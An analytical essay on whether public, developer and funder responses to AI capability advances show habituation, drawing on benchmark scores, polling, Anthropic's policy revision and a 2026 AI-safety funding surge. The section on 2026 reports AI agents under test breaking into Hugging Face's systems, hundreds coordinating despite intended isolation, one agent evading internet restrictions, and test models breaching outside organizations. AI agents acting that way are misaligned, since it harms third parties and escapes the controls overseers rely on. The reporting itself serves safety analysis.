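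The habituation claim is that when capability shocks are of similar size, each one produces less attention, caution or money than the one before. Size matters because if people react in proportion to what a model adds, five releases that each add a fifth as much as one large release will each draw a fifth of the reaction, even if nobody has got used to anything. Habituation also differs from ordinary fading, in which people lose interest in a problem because nothing new happens.

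A weak reaction to a model such as GPT-5 has at least three other possible explanations. The model may have been a smaller advance than GPT-4 was. It may have come so soon after other models that nobody could tell which one people were reacting to. Or the response may have become permanent, so that it continues without a new shock. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has a yearly budget and tests new models whether or not the public is alarmed.

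### Smaller steps, closer together

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table uses this index to compare each of several models with the previous leader. It compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a close relative of the first ChatGPT model, but this comparison is rough because Epoch has little data on early models.

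| Model | Release | Score | Gain over previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | about 13 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 |

Testing for habituation requires comparing responses to shocks of similar size, which isn't possible here because no later release was as big a step as GPT-4. GPT-5 scored almost 24 points higher than GPT-4, but other models had already achieved about nine-tenths of that gain.

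METR's estimates of models' "time horizons" show a similar pattern. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. Both gains fit the long-term trend. GPT-5 looked less impressive mainly because the gain over GPT-4 had come gradually, through models released in between.

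Progress didn't slow down as the steps got smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the jumps between leading models as faster but smaller.

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days. From February 2024 to June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and Epoch AI found that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Some of these changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtakes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 in one edition of the index but falls just short in another. Even so, at that pace a year of grant figures covers about seven changes of leader, and nobody could tell from those figures which change influenced a donor.

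Reactions depend on what people expected and whether they saw the result, as well as on the size of the gain in capability. The largest gains after GPT-4 came with o1-mini and o1, but the model that alarmed the public was DeepSeek R1, which scored 139.7, three points below o1.

The lack of a safety response to GPT-5 is poor evidence of habituation, because GPT-5 was barely a capability shock by the definition used here. It persuaded few people that AI was more capable than they had thought. OpenAI had raised expectations by comparing it to an expert with a doctorate, and many users were disappointed. Some complained that the company had taken away GPT-4o, an older model whose manner they preferred, and OpenAI soon brought it back for paying customers. Most free users had never tried a reasoning model. According to Sam Altman, fewer than 1% of them used one on a given day before GPT-5, and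 only 7% did so a few days after its release.

o3 is a better test, because it surprised specialists. When OpenAI announced it in December 2024, it scored about 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored 5%. But the public couldn't use the full model until April 2025, and R1 came out in between. That makes it difficult to separate a weak response to o3 from a response that people directed at R1.

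The strong response to Claude Mythos in 2026 counts against habituation. If people had simply stopped reacting to new models, they should not have reacted to a much bigger surprise either.

### Public concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the percentages who said they were more concerned.

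| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Pew ran the 2022 survey in December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey at the start of August. The 14-point jump in concern therefore happened as ChatGPT became famous, GPT-4 came out and experts issued public warnings. Concern didn't fall back afterwards. The share of people who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2023 and 9% in 2026.

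The steady level of worry shows that the public didn't forget about AI once the news of 2023 had passed, but people may still have become habituated to new models. If each release had added to their worries as GPT-4 apparently did, the level should have kept rising. It would also have stayed flat if people had stopped reacting to new models but kept the opinions they formed in 2023.

Differences between age groups make simple habituation less likely. Concern among adults aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points from its 2023 peak, which looks like people getting used to AI, but concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. Young people may be reacting to the job market rather than to new models, since 73% of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. Pew asked about AI in daily life, so its results can't show whether fear of losing control of AI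 followed the same path.

Search interest and news coverage are less useful for this test. Many people who type "ChatGPT" into a search engine just want to open the website, so searches rise with the number of users even if nobody is worried. News stories about AI include reports on share prices and new phones. Counts of political debate about AI have similar problems, but they kept growing after 2023. Stanford's AI Index found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose 21% in 2024.

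Some of the later attention wasn't a response to a new model. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, over three times as many as signed the 2023 pause letter. The statement came eleven weeks after GPT-5 but didn't mention it or any other particular model. Signing takes little effort and the institute had more supporters by then, so the increase doesn't prove that people cared three times as much, but it does make it hard to argue that the public had lost interest.

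Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments doubled from 2024 to 2025, even though no model released in that period was as large an advance as GPT-4. Applications to the MATS fellowship also kept growing. Both trends fit a lasting response better than habituation, although donors' growing wealth could explain some of the increase in funding.

### Developers' caution since GPT-2

AI companies might become less cautious even if the public doesn't. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

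Anyone could download GPT-2 and keep it, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can block users and add safeguards after release. So the release of far stronger chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people now use, doesn't necessarily mean that developers have got used to danger. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 achieved less than it might have, because two recent graduates built and released a similar model in August 2019, before OpenAI had finished releasing its own.

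A fairer comparison is with the open models that OpenAI released in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2. OpenAI delayed them for more safety tests, including the one on a deliberately harmful version, and then released both models at once. In 2019 the company watched how people used a small model before releasing a bigger one. By 2025 it was trying to find the dangers before release, which is not obviously a less cautious approach.

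The time allowed for testing gives more reason for concern. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, when it had previously allowed several months, and that people familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can check more in a week than a person can, but they are less likely to find a danger that nobody has thought of.

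The essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* notes that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to trigger Anthropic's stricter protections, because evaluators thought it might help novices build biological weapons. The added safeguards suggest that the company still took new capabilities seriously.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic adopted those protections under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and described the safeguards a model would need before reaching each one. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped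 that commitment. According to Slashdot's summary of a TIME article, Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported had unclear results, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and economic growth. Third, no company could provide some of the strictest safeguards by itself. RAND had concluded that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently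 not possible" and would probably need help from national-security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who had previously run Open Philanthropy, led the rewrite. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he described it as mainly a correction of design flaws. He denied that a recent rise in risk or a sudden loss of hope for regulation had prompted it. He thought the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force a long and costly pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models hadn't crossed the threshold, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable decisions.

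Competition explains the change better than habituation does. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new conditions for a delay are consistent with this, since they depend on whether Anthropic is ahead. If its leaders had stopped worrying about the dangers, they would have had little reason to keep the existing protections or to recommend much stricter ones for the whole industry. According to Epoch's figures, no model since GPT-4 has stayed on top for 100 days, so a company that paused for several months would probably lose its lead.

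One change does resemble habituation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy required a detailed argument that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new policy has only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer promises the detailed argument, although its new risk reports may include some of the same material. We'd expect people who are getting used to AI to raise a threshold as models approach it, but we'd expect the same of a company that finds the old requirement burdensome, and Anthropic's commercial interests favoured the change either way.

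How much Anthropic gave up is debatable, because the old policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without similar ones. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worried that a report wouldn't be as credible a warning as a pause, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word.

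The rewrite may tell us more about governments' reactions than about Anthropic's. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it found that advances in AI weren't enough to make this happen. Karnofsky feared that most people would see a pause by Anthropic alone as "crying wolf". Officials may have become habituated to such warnings, but they may also never have been very sensitive to them, and the American government had changed hands in the meantime.

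### Whether a muted response is reasonable

People who ignore a new model may be right to. In "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to take decades, because researchers first have to invent better methods, then companies have to turn them into products, and then organizations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Adoption is even slower in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

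If this is correct, a new model changes little on the day it comes out, and alarm at each release would be wasted effort. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving defences against hackers, which help whatever model an attacker uses. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few organisations, because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

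The argument is stronger for the economy than for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can try a new model right away while a hospital may need years to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. Whether this is enough depends on how fast defenders can fix them, and many defenders work in the slow-moving organizations the essay describes.

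A more general reply is that gradual change can hide a danger. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their economies and governments without any sudden disaster. Companies and states would replace human workers and advisers with AI, one sensible step at a time, and would have less and less reason to look after the people they no longer needed. No single release would seem to justify a strong reaction. But almost any slow trend could be hiding a disaster, so supporters of this reply need to show which changes would be hard to reverse.

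Few experiments have tested how people adjust to repeated advances in AI, but research on climate change offers a comparison. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) studied more than 2 billion Twitter posts and found that people stop remarking on unusual temperatures after a few years of them. People seem to base their idea of normal weather on roughly the previous two to eight years. But the unusual weather still put them in a worse mood. Pew's results may reflect something similar, since people can stop being surprised by AI without becoming comfortable with it.

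Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which some participants saw a graph of rising winter temperatures and others saw whether a lake had frozen each year. The two graphs showed the same trend, but people who saw the lake data thought climate change was having a bigger effect. If people judge AI in the same way, progress should worry them more when a model clearly crosses a line than when the same progress appears on a smooth index. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would work like that, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one.

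## Claude Mythos, the Hugging Face break-in and the funding surge of 2026

Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2025. That year Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model with startling hacking abilities, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's stock market listing made its founders and staff very rich. Each of these events could have brought in money, though Coefficient's giving had already doubled in 2025, before any of them happened.

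### From Mythos to the White House accord

In April, Anthropic revealed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. This was a capability shock, since people learned something new about AI without anyone suffering harm. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. This was an incident, because the agents entered a real company's systems without permission, but it was also partly a capability shock. METR, which investigated the break-in with Redwood Research, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

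| Date in 2026 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic reveals the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview | Capability shock |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face | Incident, partly a capability shock |
| 28 July | Employees of frontier labs publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" | Warning |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some of their training | Response |
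| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Warning |
| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign the White House accord | Response |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | Source of a wealth effect |

Politicians and employees reacted to the break-in within days. According to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, and cited the incident when he announced the bill. About 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed the letter of 28 July, which asked the government to slow down automated AI development. Lieu's bill meets the tests of timing and stated reason more clearly than any of the year's large grants, although he may have started work on it earlier.

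OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training, whereas no lab had announced a pause after the pause letter of 2023. OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks in August and announced a broader pause in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during tests. The recent failures of their own safeguards probably influenced both companies more than a public letter did.

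Amodei's September essay called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of three rival labs agreed, as the blog Astral Codex Ten noted. The White House accord followed. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new 'public good' fund* describes it as a framework for outside auditors and stronger internal controls, and reports that Trump accepted it while rejecting new federal regulation.

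### How much each funder gave

The table gives AI safety funding in millions of dollars. Only Coefficient's figures are the funder's own totals for this work, and most of the others are rough estimates.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | about 30 | over 60 | about 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | 0 | about 250 |
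| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13 | 35 | 20 to 40 |

The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, so Longview moved about $177 million in half a year. The estimate for 2026 assumes the second half would match the first.

The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, as the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich mentioned in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* The $250 million is a generous guess at how much of this would go to AI safety, because the foundation's "AI resilience" programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, now sits on the foundation's board, according to 80,000 Hours (2026).

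Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give about as much in 2026 as in 2025, despite the year's shocks. Tallinn had been funding AI safety for years and already expected startling models, so their arrival gave him less reason to change his plans. He also put money into a new fund, Lightcone Commons, so his total giving may have grown.

### The largest grants

The largest grant went to Resolution, the non-profit that Geoffrey Irving founded after leaving Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The firm part alone is almost as much as the $111 million that McAleese counted in grants to the entire field in 2024. Resolution wants AI systems to do part of the theoretical work on alignment, so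 it will spend heavily on computing power as well as people.

Published figures for Redwood Research's funding differ because they come from different dates. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that its grantmakers had recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years. It is unclear from either source whether the larger sum includes any of the earlier grant, so adding them might count some money twice. This section therefore treats the $36 million as part of the growth in 2025 and only the later sum as part of the growth in 2026.

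Redwood had about ten safety staff in McAleese's 2025 tables. With more than $35 million a year, it will have to hire very quickly or buy a lot of computing power.

Coefficient also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double what it had given the institute over the previous four years. This raises its average yearly support from less than $8.5 million to about $23 million. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity. Redwood and Epoch will spend most of this money after 2026.

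### Whether the shocks caused the surge

The Resolution grant can't have been a response to the break-in. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), dated 10 July, reports that Resolution had announced the money that week, and OpenAI's report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. The grant could have been a response to Mythos, since approval came six weeks after the first conversation, which suggests that talks began around May. But Resolution gives a different advance in AI as a reason for its work. It thinks the best models have recently become able to make real progress on theoretical research, and so can help with the theory of alignment.

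Coefficient's plans from before Mythos give a better idea of what would have happened without it. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published on 12 March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that people who expected very powerful AI soon had made much better predictions than he had. He had half expected progress to slow each year, but it hadn't. He also wrote that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a surge of new giving, and that Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, which provides most of Coefficient's money, wanted to give faster.

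So Coefficient already had its main reasons for giving more before Mythos appeared. But Berger warned in the same letter that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some staff would be starting new organizations that couldn't use much money until 2027 or 2028. Six months later, Coefficient expected to give nearly three times as much as in 2025.

Mythos and the break-in are two possible causes of the change between March and September, and Coefficient's own procedures are a third. In the spring it shortened its investigations and changed its approval rules, so that a typical grant needs active agreement from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A funder with a long list of promising projects could give much more after such a change without learning anything new about AI.

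The growth exceeds the recent trend. If Coefficient's AI safety commitments had grown by the same proportion in 2026 as in 2025, they would have reached about $730 million, roughly $270 million less than it now expects. But 2025 was an unusual year to project from. Coefficient's technical safety team had started slowly, then raised its grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In early 2025 the team decided that better AI models made safety experiments more useful, and it published a detailed call for proposals. Its grantees were also growing. FAR, one of the research groups founded in 2022, secured over $30 million from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

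The best evidence that the break-in affected funding is that Coefficient committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of those decisions could have followed the break-in, because Coefficient can now move quickly. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. But it hasn't published a list of the August grants. If it approved the Redwood and Epoch funding that month, those two account for about two-fifths of the total, and Epoch mainly measures AI progress, which has little to do with a break-in.

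Coefficient Giving mentions the break-in only when describing Redwood's part in the investigation. It doesn't name Mythos, but one of its stated reasons for giving more is "rapid progress", which could easily include that model.

On 24 August, five weeks after the break-in became public, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) links the offer to its recent release of two open models and doesn't mention the break-in.

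### Richer donors or changed beliefs

Coefficient's spending on causes unrelated to AI also rose, which suggests that its funders had become more willing to give in general. On 23 July it announced $1 billion for the charities that GiveWell recommends, mostly in global health (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*). Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", meaning that they would eventually use up their fortune instead of preserving it. The Observer put Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion in November 2025. Given their plans to spend so much, they would probably have given more to AI safety in 2026 even without a shock.

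But AI safety's share of Coefficient's giving also grew. In 2025 total giving rose by just over 50%, to more than $1 billion, while AI safety commitments doubled, which raised their share of the total from about a quarter to about a third. Berger then expected total giving to grow by another 50% in 2026, according to BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*, but by September Smith was reporting that Coefficient would give away $2 billion, about half of it for AI safety.

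The totals for 2026 are not quite consistent. Coefficient's expected commitments to AI safety, GiveWell and biosecurity alone add up to more than $2 billion, perhaps because some of them cover several years. But AI safety's share grew enough to suggest that Coefficient's view of AI changed, as Berger's letter indicates. That change began well before April 2026 and came from years of steady progress in AI, and Mythos at most sped it up.

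### The stock market listing

The wave of donors that Coefficient expects depends on AI companies selling shares to the public, which lets founders and staff sell their own. Berger told Smith that the new fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This figure covers giving to every cause and comes from a model that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe published in May. She estimated that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets, and assumed that donors would give away 10% of that each year.

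The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 10%. Reich, who debated it with Berger for Asterisk, said that wealthy people have usually given away 1% to 1.5% of their money a year, even during earlier waves of philanthropy. At that rate the same assets would produce only $4 billion to $6 billion. He worried especially about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors a full tax deduction immediately but have no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answered that the average can be that high even if many accounts sit untouched for decades.

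Reich also suggested that Ransohoff's estimate might be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to save their donations for later. If he is right, donors' beliefs about AI will affect how quickly their wealth reaches charities, which makes the two causes even harder to separate.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported. Anthropic also matches staff donations, giving three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer employees,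 according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

This money can't have paid for the surge of 2026, because many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. But the prospect of the listing affected decisions months earlier. Coefficient wanted organizations to expand before the new donors arrived, since hiring takes time, and Resolution cited the coming money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation as a reason to be more ambitious. A wealth effect can start before anyone has the cash, which makes it easy to mistake for a response to that month's AI news.

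Nobody knows how much of the new money will go to AI safety. Charities working on poverty and animal welfare are also courting Anthropic's staff, and at least one founder planned to give to a government savings programme for American children. Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which could spend some of the money on the effects of AI on jobs. The fund will be a company that Anthropic owns, not an independent charity. But even a small share of the new money would be a large sum for AI safety. Just 5% of Ransohoff's annual total would be about $1.9 billion, nearly twice what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026.

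### Too few grantmakers and founders

Money is no longer the main limit on the field's growth. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient after two and a half years, said he had low confidence in the estimate and had spent 20 minutes on it. If it's roughly right, $1 billion a year comes to between $17 million and $33 million per grantmaker.

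Coefficient Giving still named staff time as its main constraint. Hazell had regularly seen it reject or delay proposals that seemed good enough to fund, because nobody had time to assess them. It had also paused its open call for AI governance projects, partly so that staff could look for projects themselves. The staff shortage is less severe than in 2023, when Ajeya Cotra was Coefficient's only grantmaker working mainly on technical safety, but she and other experienced staff left in 2025.

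A funder with plenty of money and few staff will tend to make bigger grants, because assessing one grant of $100 million takes far less work than assessing a hundred grants of $1 million. Most of Coefficient's grants of more than $20 million for global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, date from 2026. Faster approval and larger sums also make mistakes more serious. It will take a few years to tell whether the 2026 grants were as well chosen as the smaller, earlier ones.

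There are also too few people ready to start organizations. In September Coefficient Giving launched a search for founders, which its *Project Tailwind* (2026) describes as a call for ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization around it, according to Astral Codex Ten. It particularly hopes to attract people who work at frontier labs. But those labs can pay researchers millions of dollars a year, so the boom that enriches donors also makes hiring more expensive. Resolution pays well above the usual non-profit salary but still can't match the shares that lab employees receive. Some of those employees may find it easier to leave once they can sell their shares.

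Jacob Tsimerman is a rare case of a prominent person entering AI safety from outside the field. He won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in summer 2026. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that he first announced he would join OpenAI, then started the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley. Tsimerman told her he was afraid for "our safety".

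Coefficient provided the institute's first $10 million, the grant it approved in 12 days, and the institute was still looking for other funders in November. It planned to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. One hundred would be about a sixth of the technical safety staff McAleese counted in 2025. Astral Codex Ten recommended the jobs to mathematicians depressed by AI's progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For them, that progress may have been a bigger capability shock than Mythos.

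AI companies could add more people to safety work than any of these projects by moving their own staff. When Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to direct more of the company's talent towards "double- and triple-checking" that its systems are safe and secure, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Some of the engineers who move will probably do ordinary security work that any software company needs.

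### A narrow field in Washington

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht argues that AI safety groups in Washington aren't ready for the new money. He thinks there are only a handful of them and most follow the same strategy. His main example is a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strictest state rules on advanced AI into enforceable federal ones and strengthened the government's testing center. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and one ran advertisements against Trahan.

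Leicht sees two reasons for this. The groups believe that public concern is rising and that a better offer will come, and they depend on a broad alliance with labour unions, child-safety campaigners and populists who would never accept the exchange. He considers both choices defensible, but complains that donors who disagree with this strategy have almost nowhere else to give, so new money will either expand the existing groups or stay unspent. He admits that he liked the draft law.

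Later events have given some support to the groups' decision to wait. By October Anthropic was proposing that the government be able to block a model that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But Trump had rejected new federal regulation, so waiting had not yet produced a law.

Donors have also found more ways to spend on politics than Leicht's description suggests. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on American elections in the 2026 cycle, supporting both Democrats and Republicans. The donors mostly wanted to counter the AI industry's political spending. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, started giving after he saw the fundraising of Leading the Future, a group backed by technology executives and investors. Donors like him were responding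 to a well-funded political opponent rather than to a capability shock or an incident.

### Critics who think the field is already too rich

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of the AI safety movement, objects to the amount of money involved. In posts collected on the page *Test Information Space*, she raised two earlier estimates of funding for work on existential risk from AI, one from $500 million to about $1.1 billion and the other from $883 million to about $1.5 billion, by adding the cryptocurrency gift that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. Much of that gift is still unspent, so her totals are useful for judging how much the movement could spend but too high as a measure of the work funded so far. Her larger point, that AI safety is no longer a poor field, is hard to dispute, since Coefficient alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

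The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, goes further and accuses people connected with effective altruism of using the Hugging Face break-in to promote a slowdown they had already planned. It points out that the two non-profits that helped organize the employees' letter have financial or personal ties to the movement. These ties are evidence that earlier funding made a quick response possible, as it did for the statements of 2023. They don't show that the employees who signed were insincere, or that anyone invented the danger. OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had carried out the attack.

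### Dependence on AI companies' share prices

The listings create a more serious problem. Coefficient funds Redwood, one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the break-in, and much of Coefficient's future money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of the companies is coming to depend on their market value. On the first day of trading, Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price, which added about $19 billion to the value of the founders' pledge, and a fall in the share price could remove as much.

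Funders who depend on AI fortunes could also be reluctant to support work that might hurt the companies. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, but a spokesperson has said that they moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. The value of that stake still depends on Anthropic's success.

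In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asked other people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's own model, but would personally have guessed higher. Chen suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash would hit most of the field's large donors at once, whereas the collapse of FTX in 2022 removed only one.

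Another of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter, because safety funding would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That depends on why the shares fell. If progress slowed, the danger would shrink along with the money. But Chen also imagined the government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival, in which case the money could disappear while AI kept improving. Multi-year grants, such as Epoch's, offer some protection against this, as long as the donor has already sold the shares.

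## Pandemic preparedness, Sputnik and Three Mile Island as precedents

It is too early to tell whether the AI safety funding of 2026 will last, but there are records of how governments and industries changed their spending after earlier shocks. American spending on epidemic preparedness is a well-known case of funding that rose after a crisis and then fell. The launch of Sputnik, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Chelyabinsk meteor each came shortly before the founding of an institution that still exists.

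### Why attention fades

*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a five-stage cycle in public attention to social problems. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem, though it may already be serious. Then something alarms the public, and people are eager to solve the problem quickly. Next they realize what they would have to give up to solve it. Their interest gradually declines, and after that the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention.

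Downs wrote that the institutions people create while they are alarmed "almost always persist". His theory therefore implies that spending will jump, fall back and settle above its old level.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's theory on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. In policy areas with a peak in the 1940s or 1960s, this activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. That supports Downs only loosely, because abolishing an agency counts as activity, and because Peters and Hogwood include education, although their own table puts its peak in the 1970s, when the data end. They also noticed a gap in the theory: if people discover the costs only after a law has passed, there is already an agency with staff and clients who will defend it.

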